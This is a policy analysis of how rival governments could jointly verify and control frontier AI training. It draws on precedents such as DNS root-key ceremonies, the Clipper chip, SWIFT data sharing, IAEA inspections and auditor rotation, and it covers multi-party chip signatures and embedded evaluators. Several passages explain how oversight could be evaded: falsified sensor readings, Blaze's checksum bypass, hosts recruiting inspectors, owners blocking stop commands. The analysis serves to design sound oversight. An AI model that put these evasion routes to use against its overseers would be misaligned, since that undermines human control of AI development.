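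The system has coped well with absences and broken equipment. On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff found a malfunction in a safe at El Segundo. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay but no interruption of service. A participant recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that a locksmith spent two days drilling the safe open and that the ceremony took place on February 15. That April, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Four of them sent their keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony covered nine months instead of three and that ICANN's board approved the plan in advance.

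These solutions kept the internet running but weakened the division of control. In April 2020, one organization held the keys of enough outside officers to start the device. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) makes a similar exception permanent. If the officers are unavailable and a deadline is close, PTI may drill open the deposit boxes and film the event. If it cannot reach either site, it may create a temporary key elsewhere. The officers therefore cannot block the system for long, and mainly serve to make misuse easy to notice.

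PTI relies heavily on openness. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the device logs for the ceremony of April 30, 2026, so outsiders can check every step. Wessels and Arends report in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that replacing the root key, which took from 2024 to 2026, went smoothly and predictably, though they work for Verisign and ICANN.

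An AI monitoring archive could copy the spare sites, the published scripts and the cameras, but not the advance signing. The officers know months ahead what they will have to sign, whereas nobody knows in advance which suspicious file the institutes will need to open. China would also be unlikely to trust an archive whose American operator could drill into the boxes, and the United States would object to a Chinese operator with the same power. A neutral host would help, but both governments would still want their own guards at the safe.

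### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authorization listen in. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government split into two components, and an investigator needed both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, held one component, and a division of the Treasury held the other.

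The government gave each of the two agencies an 80-bit component. Combining the components bit by bit produced the 80-bit key, and one component alone revealed nothing about it. If the government had cut the key in half, each agency would have had only 40 bits left to guess, or about a trillion possibilities, which a determined agency could have searched. The division was much weaker politically. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch and answered to the same president, so critics doubted that either would resist pressure from the White House. Foreign customers had even less reason to trust two American agencies with their keys.

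The escrow also depended on data sent by the caller's own device. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified it and contained the call's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip accepted any block with a correct 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would then be fully encrypted, but investigators could not use the false block to decrypt it, even if both agencies released their components. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had given up on the scheme by 1996.

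A state could deceive Greywater's institutes in the same way, by sending the archive false or incomplete readings. The institutes would open the file correctly and find nothing wrong. A cryptographic commitment would reveal only changes made after the data was committed, so the split key is only as useful as the physical checks on the sensors.

### European bank records in American hands

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly began collecting records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006. SWIFT later moved its European records out of American reach, so the Treasury needed Europe's consent. A 2010 agreement gave the EU and the United States shared control of the program, although it divides access through legal powers rather than cryptography.

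The US Treasury sends each request for data to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the data are necessary for fighting terrorism and that the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT sends the records to the United States only after Europol approves, and Treasury analysts there search them. Overseers, including people the EU has appointed, watch the searches and can stop them.

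The first audit suggested that Europol's check was mostly a formality. The Joint Supervisory Body, which then supervised Europol's data protection, inspected it in November 2010. The inspectors found the written requests too abstract to judge whether the data were necessary, yet Europol had approved every one. Treasury officials had explained some requests orally on condition that nobody took notes, so the inspectors could not tell why Europol had agreed.

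A later audit was much more favorable. In February 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor examined the six most recent requests and Europol's written analysis of each (EDPS 2019). Statewatch's *European Data Protection Supervisor* quotes its conclusion that Europol "manages well" the checks and uses information beyond the request itself to judge necessity. But nine years into the agreement, Europol still had trouble getting the facts it needed to decide whether to approve the requests. The most important of the Supervisor's eight recommendations was that Europol should be able to ask the Treasury for more information, as eucrim's *Compliance with Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme Agreement* reports.

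Neither audit shows how often Europol would reject a bad request. Europol also has a reason to approve requests, because the program helps European police. The program produced more than 58,000 leads for EU member states between 2019 and 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. The European Commission based its favorable 2022 review on information from the Treasury and Europol, the two bodies with the largest stake in the program. In at least one joint review, however, the EU team chose a random sample of searches to check in Washington, which is better evidence than figures the Treasury selected.

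Auditors could test an AI agreement's key holders by mixing a few requests that break the rules in with the real ones, for example requests for far more data than the stated suspicion justifies. A holder that catches 90% of bad requests would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, so one that approved all three would almost certainly not be checking properly. Such tests matter because even a high threshold can fail if holders approve requests out of habit. If three of Greywater's five institutes approve everything, the other two can't block a bad request.

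The bank records also show the risk of giving another party a copy of the data. Europol can refuse the next transfer, but it cannot retrieve records that are already in the United States. European overseers can stop a search only because the Treasury gives them access to its systems. Rivals would do better to keep the files in the archive and release only answers to individual questions. Even then, Washington and Beijing would lack the shared goal that helped the EU and the United States, which both wanted the program to find the same terrorists.

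### Signatures before a training run

Some researchers would split control of the chips as well as the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a "start switch" for risky training runs, which several parties (perhaps regulators, independent auditors or an international body) would control through digital votes and vetoes. AI chips would start work only after all the parties had signed the workload. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

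At Greywater, the developer could describe a planned run and compute a hash of the description and the code. The signatories would study the plan and sign the hash, and a security processor on each chip would check the signatures and the hash before the run began. MIRI's draft treaty also requires two approvals, but from inspectors at the site, so a dishonest host could try to start the run without their approval. If the chips checked the signatures, the host would have to defeat the hardware as well.

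Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) includes the same mechanism in a plan to control the spread of advanced chips. Countries without an approved system of AI regulation could not import the chips, and smuggled chips would be useless without the signatures. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto". But the countries that make the chips would be members of the agreement, and Belfield expects them to be mainly the United States and its allies. If they also controlled the signatures, China would see one bloc holding several vetoes.

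In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that run certain work only under an expiring license signed by all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. They prefer expiring licenses to a remote stop command because the chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. If the hardware is secure, the owner cannot fake a renewal without the signatories' keys. The governments would decide at the start whether to allow a run, and could stop it at any later renewal by withholding their signatures.

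Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent permissive action links, which are locks that require several authorized people to release a nuclear weapon. However, those people all serve the same government and want the weapon to work if that government orders its use. A rival could refuse to sign for competitive reasons, as it could under MIRI's draft. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that shared control could stop reckless developers but would also give each veto holder enormous power over technical progress.

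The signatories would also face Europol's problem. They would need enough detail to judge a run's risk, but that detail might be a trade secret or a matter of national security. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting what developers must disclose and perhaps using zero-knowledge proofs, with which a developer could show that a run was below a size limit without revealing the code. Signatories could not use such a proof to determine whether a new training method was dangerous if nobody yet understood the method.

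### When a signatory does not answer

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and put multi-party approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype. The open questions included how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, how much delay the approvals would cause, and what to do if a signatory does not respond.

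Expiring licenses make the last question more pressing. If Greywater's licenses lasted a week, its 23-day run would need four. Suppose five governments had to sign each license, and each independently failed to do so 10% of the time. The run would have only a 12% chance of finishing without interruption. If signatures from any three of the five were enough, the chance would be 97%, but two governments could no longer stop a run that alarmed them.

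Treating silence as consent would keep the run going, but it would reward anyone who could delay a message or disable a signatory's office for a few days. Petrie and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a chip without a valid license is limited to a minimal set of permitted uses. It might still work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had already approved. Hospitals could then keep using an approved model while governments argued about a new one.

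This fallback also has risks. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably force owners to install corrections to the minimal rules, so a loophole might be permanent. A model that seemed safe when the authorities approved it could prove dangerous years later. A government that could approve models by itself could use that power to escape the shared rules.

More recent work has tested related ideas but not the start switch. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a security module that accepts new rules for an AI system only if M of N authorized people have signed them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (October 2026) tested k-of-n signing for decisions about AI agents that had halted. With three signatories and 1,000 decisions in each of seven scenarios, the software accepted decisions with enough valid signatures and rejected those with too few. It also caught an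 attempt to count one person's signature twice. These tests show that software can count signatures correctly, which was the easier part of the problem. They did not involve hostile governments, signatories who failed to reply, or chips whose owner wanted to cheat.

A working start switch might also cover less than its designers hoped. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly improve models after training, for example by letting them reason for longer or try a problem many times. A model improved this way might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach an ability that would take another model 10²⁶. If the signatories had to approve only training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the first model would not need their approval.

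## Can national and independent bodies each verify part of the system under a shared standard?

In federated verification, each body checks its own part of the system and the others rely on its findings. This needs fewer joint decisions than a start switch, which requires several governments to agree on every large training run. An American institute could check American data centers while a Chinese institute checked Chinese ones, and neither country would have to admit its rival's inspectors every week. The main worry is that each institute would go easy on its own country's companies.

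In this design, the members first agree on a standard, for example that inspectors must count the chips at every large site twice a year and compare the site's power use with its declared work. Each member's institute then applies the standard at home. If the institute in Greywater's host state finds that the site follows the rules, it issues a certificate, and the other members accept it as if their own institutes had issued it. Trade negotiators call this mutual recognition. Finally, outside auditors check the institute by reading its files and re-inspecting some of the sites it has cleared.

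Each institute decides alone about its own territory, which is a 1-of-1 rule. Capturing one institute is therefore enough to hide a violation in that country, though it reveals no secrets from the others. Suppose each of ten members has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of having a lax institute. The chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a company trying to avoid the rules could move to that country. If audits found and corrected 80% of lax institutes, the chance that at least one remained lax would fall to about 18%.

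### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or AI projects. It would check whether a state's regulations meet international standards and whether the state enforces them. National regulators would still supervise developers.

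As the penalty for failing certification, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Certification could require states to impose both bans, so that no member could profit by trading with outsiders. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major powers could start the system and that access to their markets would draw in the rest. Their proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, the kind rivals are likely to fear most.

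The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) explains that these bodies monitor whether countries adopt good regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments act on its audits. In 2015 it warned of serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding charter flights. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, after Thailand overhauled its regulator.

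FATF sends experts from its member countries to review one another and publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks often treat customers from listed countries as riskier. Since 2013, FATF has rated a country's results separately from its laws, because a government can pass model laws and barely enforce them. But the list puts much less pressure on powerful countries. A 2016 FATF review found serious gaps in American rules on identifying who owns a company, but FATF never put the United States on the gray list. An AI organization would have even more trouble refusing to certify the United States, since its members would then have to stop importing American AI.

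No government has yet founded such an organization. Belfield proposes that only certified states be allowed to import advanced chips, and expects the certifying agency to grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes. It would start with joint evaluations and only later monitor compliance and try out data center audits. In September 2026, more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*).

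Countries would first have to agree on which models the standard covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all the jurisdictions it covered regulate the same four functions in similar terms. But of the 17 that define which models they regulate, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Two descriptions have no obvious midpoint that governments could settle on, as there is between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

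Many countries have the legal mechanisms for mutual recognition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, checks whether each country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement. These arrangements cover testing laboratories and certifiers in many industries, so a country's membership doesn't mean that others accept its government's findings about AI.

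### Sharing data instead of findings

Governments don't have to trust each other's findings if they can all analyze the same data. The organization preparing for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to take effect works this way. About nine in ten of its planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories are already running. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive traces in the air.

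Institutions in the host countries generally run the monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to a common technical standard. They send digitally signed data to a center in Vienna, which gives member states the raw data and a list of detected events. The center's analysts can screen out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will also need a vote of the treaty organization's Executive Council. If someone gained control of the center and made it overlook a test, any government with good seismologists could still find the test in the raw data.

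The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty depends on host countries to keep sending data from their stations. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, and within days several Russian air-sampling stations stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. The treaty was not in force, partly because the United States and China had signed but not ratified it. But all the members could see that the data was missing, and stations in other countries kept recording.

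AI would be harder to monitor this way. A nuclear explosion shakes seismometers thousands of kilometers away, and the readings reveal few secrets about the country that recorded them. A training run gives off hardly any signal that crosses a border, apart from heat that satellites can detect, and its detailed logs contain trade secrets. Members could probably all share chip sales records, satellite images, total power use and hashes, but they would still need local institutes to examine code and customers' data.

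| | If members share findings | If members share data |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | The local institute | Each member for itself |
| How a host could cheat | Issue a false certificate | Falsify or interrupt the readings |
| What happens to secrets | They stay in the host country | Every member sees what is in the data |
| Where skill is needed | In the local institute and the audit team | In every country that wants its own view |

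### How Euratom and the IAEA divided the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) spent decades settling how far the IAEA should rely on Euratom's inspections. Euratom was already inspecting civilian nuclear material in its member countries when the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. West Germany, Italy and other Euratom members did not want a second set of inspectors. The Soviet Union and others objected that a group of allies inspecting itself would prove nothing.

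An agreement signed in 1973 kept both the Euratom and IAEA inspectorates. Euratom carries out its own inspections and reports its findings to the IAEA, which considers how effective Euratom's system is when deciding how much inspection to do itself. But the IAEA must verify those findings, partly through its own measurements, and this led to years of complaints about duplicated work. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share equipment and laboratories and to avoid sending two inspectors to do one inspector's job. Each could still reach its own conclusions, and the IAEA substantially cut its inspection effort in the countries covered by the agreement.

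A similar agreement for AI could leave routine checks to national institutes and let a joint American and Chinese team repeat any measurement. At Greywater, the local institute would count the chips and read the meters, and the joint team could recount the chips in any hall it chose. A few random visits could easily miss a single false certificate, but if a country had only ten large data centers, the team could visit them all.

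The IAEA's measurements are also easier to reproduce than AI evaluations. Inspectors who weigh the same uranium should get the same answer, but the result of an AI evaluation depends on how the team prompts the model, so two teams may get different results.

### The network of AI institutes

Several governments are working on that problem together. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China or India: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan,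 Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran their first joint test, using three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. To compare methods, they used two testing platforms and documented choices such as the randomness of the model's answers and the limits on their length, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another, which tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. In July 2026 the network completed its first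 guidance on best practice, which covers how to make evaluations comparable and how to draw out a model's full abilities.

All of this helps create a common standard, but the other three steps are mostly missing. The joint exercises tested models, not data centers, and did not commit any member to accept another's findings or let outsiders audit its institute.

Even close allies can block each other's verifiers. In 2026 the US government asked American developers not to show new models to the British institute before release, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The US government dropped the request in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. A foreign institute therefore needs the goodwill of both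 the developer and its government.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent organizations could do some of the local verification. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on accounts of the terms in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

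| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff work inside the company for four months under scoped rules of access | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
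| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI examine a handful of models for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Under terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

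OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

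In an earlier project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded program, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redaction makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

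In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is good evidence that METR was independent of its host, but a foreign government would have to take METR's word for conclusions whose main evidence it could not see. An international agreement could require evaluators to give their full, unredacted reviews to the joint auditors. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

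The evaluators also depend on the companies in less visible ways. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and in early October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that displeased the companies could lose the access it needs. No law obliges the companies to continue either, since they promised outside assessments under a White House accord that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

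### When the regulators relied on Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of delegated certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf because it lacks the staff to check everything. Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful and let a single faulty sensor activate it. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and the officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change. Foreign regulators had largely accepted the FAA's certificate. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

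The plane seemed to have passed several checks, but most of them relied on Boeing's own work. They therefore added little more protection than several monitors reading the same faulty power meter. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also had reason to please their managers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

Defenders of federated verification can cite the response to the second MAX crash. China grounded the plane the day after the crash, European regulators did so a day later, and the FAA followed on the third day. The foreign regulators could act first because they had kept the power to withdraw their acceptance of the American certificate. The European regulator then did its own review and cleared the plane two months after the FAA did. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf,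 and banned their managers from interfering.

An AI agreement could include a right to suspend recognition immediately, independent checks of the most dangerous systems, and legal protection for verifiers inside companies. But regulators withdrew their recognition of the Boeing 737 MAX only after people had died, though they could then ground every plane. Suspending the certificate of a company's dangerous AI model would not recover copies that had already leaked.

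### Lenient countries and unequal skill

Shipowners have long been able to register their ships in whichever country has the loosest rules. Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves, whatever certificates the ships carried. European authorities have coordinated these inspections since 1982 and publish lists of the countries whose ships they detain most often. Governments could similarly test foreign AI models before allowing their sale, and test models from countries with poor records more often.

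This works because a ship has to enter port to earn money, but a company or government that used a model only for its own research would never have to submit it to a foreign tester. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Market checks can therefore catch a lax regulator whose companies export their AI, but only inspectors, auditors or spies can catch a government that hides its own project.

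Countries also differ in their ability to test models. India is one of the world's largest AI markets, but no Indian body is dedicated to independently testing the models released there, according to Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. An institute that can't test models properly might approve an unsafe one in good faith, and it can't judge whether to recognize another country's certificate.

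Komaitis would accredit institutes only once they had shown the technical skill and security to handle advanced systems, and would connect them so they could learn from each other. Cybersecurity developed this way after the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988. Countries and companies formed their own response teams, which have exchanged information since 1990 through a forum called FIRST. The test-ban organization also helps less experienced members by sending them processed results along with the raw data.

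Few countries have a site like Greywater, so not every country needs to be able to audit one. But if only a few institutes could supply auditors, they would in effect decide whose certificates counted. Most of the skilled institutes in the current network belong to the United States and its allies, so China could raise the same objection to their audits that Dong makes to American standards.

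## Does rotating or randomly assigning overseers keep them independent?

Rotation can make overseers harder to corrupt, but it replaces experienced people with newcomers. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI show why someone might accept that loss of experience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping outside evaluators inside AI companies continuously, so that they learn the systems and notice changes as they happen, but it also warns that long proximity could threaten their independence. Rotation moves overseers on before they grow loyal to the people they oversee, and random assignment stops the inspected party from choosing its overseer.

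An AI agreement could rotate three kinds of post.

| What rotates | How this could weaken capture | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual inspectors | It breaks up friendships and corrupt bargains at a site | Newcomers must learn the site, and more people learn its secrets |
| The head of the monitoring body | No country's candidate runs the staff for long | Work loses continuity, and a state can time a violation for a friendly head |
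| The states that hold seats or keys | An attacker has to win over new holders again and again | New holders may lack skill, and one bloc may dominate some terms |

### Bribery among strangers

The best-known test of staff rotation was a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, reported in Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published in final form as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). Half the participants played firms and half played public officials, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could pay a fee of two talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official up to nine. An official who accepted received three times the offer. The official then made either an honest decision, which paid both players 36 talers, or a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants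 three. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

Suppose a firm pays a bribe of six talers. If the official makes the corrupt decision, both players finish the round with 48 talers. But the official could take the bribe, decide honestly and finish with 54. When the same firm and official are paired every round, a cheated firm would probably stop paying, so the official has a reason to keep the bargain. That reason disappears when the pairs change every round, so firms have less reason to offer bribes.

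Abbink compared 54 participants in changing pairs with 36 who had kept the same partner in an earlier experiment. Rotation cut the average offer by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions by 67%, from 43.3% to 14.3%.

Later experiments found more consistent effects of rotation on officials than on the firms that bribe them. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a stranger's favor, but firms' reactions differed between the countries. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but it reduced the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of bad decisions that followed.

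These experiments test an ideal form of rotation, in which partners are anonymous and change every round. Inspectors at Greywater would know their hosts and stay for months. Abbink also points out that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though a city and a committee member may deal with each other only once. A state that wants to hide one decisive training run may likewise need only one favor. Rotation also doesn't weaken an inspector's loyalty to their own government, since the next inspector from that country will answer to the same government.

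### Random auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment of auditors. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private firms to measure their emissions. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, so the system already included rotation. But each factory chose and paid its auditor, and could replace one lenient firm with another. An audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees, which was often too little to cover the required measurements.

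Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years and put about half under a new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

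Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors.

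The researchers introduced random assignment together with central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A randomly chosen auditor might still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them, and a well-paid one might still take a bribe if nobody checked the results. The three-year limit had clearly not been enough while factories could choose their auditors.

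An AI agreement would therefore do better to copy the whole package than to rely on random assignment alone. Today, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Member states could instead pay evaluators from a common fund, assign them at random and send a joint team to repeat a fifth of their measurements. A single false report would then have only a 20% chance of being checked, but an evaluator who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked. Central payment may matter even more for AI than for factories, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

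### Who is in the draw?

Random assignment protects a site only if the pool of inspectors is large and the host can't influence who is in it. Suppose an agreement has 30 inspectors, Greywater's host has secretly recruited three of them, and each visit requires a team of three. A random draw would have a 1 in 4,060 chance of picking all three recruits. It would have a 28% chance of picking at least one, but a recruit would usually serve alongside honest colleagues who could contradict a false report.

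If the host can reject names until only six remain, and it keeps its three recruits on the list, the chance of a completely corrupt team rises to one in 20. The challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues propose have this weakness, because the inspectors need the host's approval. Each state could instead strike a few names from the list once a year, before anyone knows which site will need a team.

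The two governments would also have to trust the draw. They could pick the team with a random number they generate together, as Cankaya and colleagues propose for network traffic.

### The seven-year limit on chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, normally limits its professional staff to seven years of service. In 2023, 35 inspectors reached that limit, including 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the whole inspectorate at about 100 people, so roughly a third reached the limit in one year. If the OPCW had spread start dates evenly, about 14 would have reached it each year. The timing was especially bad because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during the pandemic.

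The OPCW has repeatedly made exceptions to the rule. A decision by the OPCW (2011) revised a "one-time measure" from 2003 that had already changed in 2006. Since 2014, it has been able to rehire former inspectors. They can now return for up to three years if no other qualified candidate is available, and may fill up to a fifth of inspector posts. In 2023, the member states let the director-general keep up to ten staff members for up to three extra years. Under a decision by the OPCW (2025), up to 20 former staff members at a time can serve a second seven-year term, normally after three years away.

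Some governments resisted these changes for reasons unrelated to capture. OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023) records a concern that general rehiring would further disadvantage under-represented regions. A limit on service regularly opens jobs to people from other countries, so if an AI agreement adopted one, it might be hard to relax later, even if the inspectorate was losing vital skills.

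The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They must leave that plant after seven years but can continue their careers elsewhere in the agency. This seems a better model for AI because it breaks up local relationships without forcing experts out of the inspectorate.

### How long should an inspector stay at one site?

The best term length depends on how long new inspectors take to learn the site and how quickly hosts can win them over. Suppose learning takes six months, and at the start of each year the host has a 5% chance of winning over an inspector who is still honest. An inspector who has been won over stays that way until replaced. These figures are invented, but they show how the harm from inexperience and the harm from lost independence change with the length of the term.

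| Length of term | Share of time spent learning | Average share of time captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 5% |
| 2 years | 25% | 7% |
| 3 years | 17% | 10% |
| 5 years | 10% | 14% |
| 7 years | 7% | 18% |
| 10 years | 5% | 24% |

A five-year term would be best if a captured inspector did as much harm as an untrained one, and a three-year term would be best if a captured inspector did twice as much. Frequent rotation does somewhat less harm in a field that changes quickly, because even veterans have to keep relearning their work.

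The calculation leaves out the risk of spying. If 2% of recruits were spies from the start, one inspector serving for ten years would carry a 2% risk of admitting a spy, while five inspectors serving two years each would carry a risk of almost 10%. Short terms are therefore better suited to inspectors who count chips than to inspectors who read a company's code.

### Hiring people whom AI companies also want

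AI companies pay senior engineers several times what international inspectors earn. Even the OPCW's director of verification earns only about $191,000 a year, according to *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*. The OPCW reopened that vacancy in 2026 to find more candidates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that arms control agencies usually recruit from fields with fewer jobs in private industry, so they have little experience competing with companies for staff.

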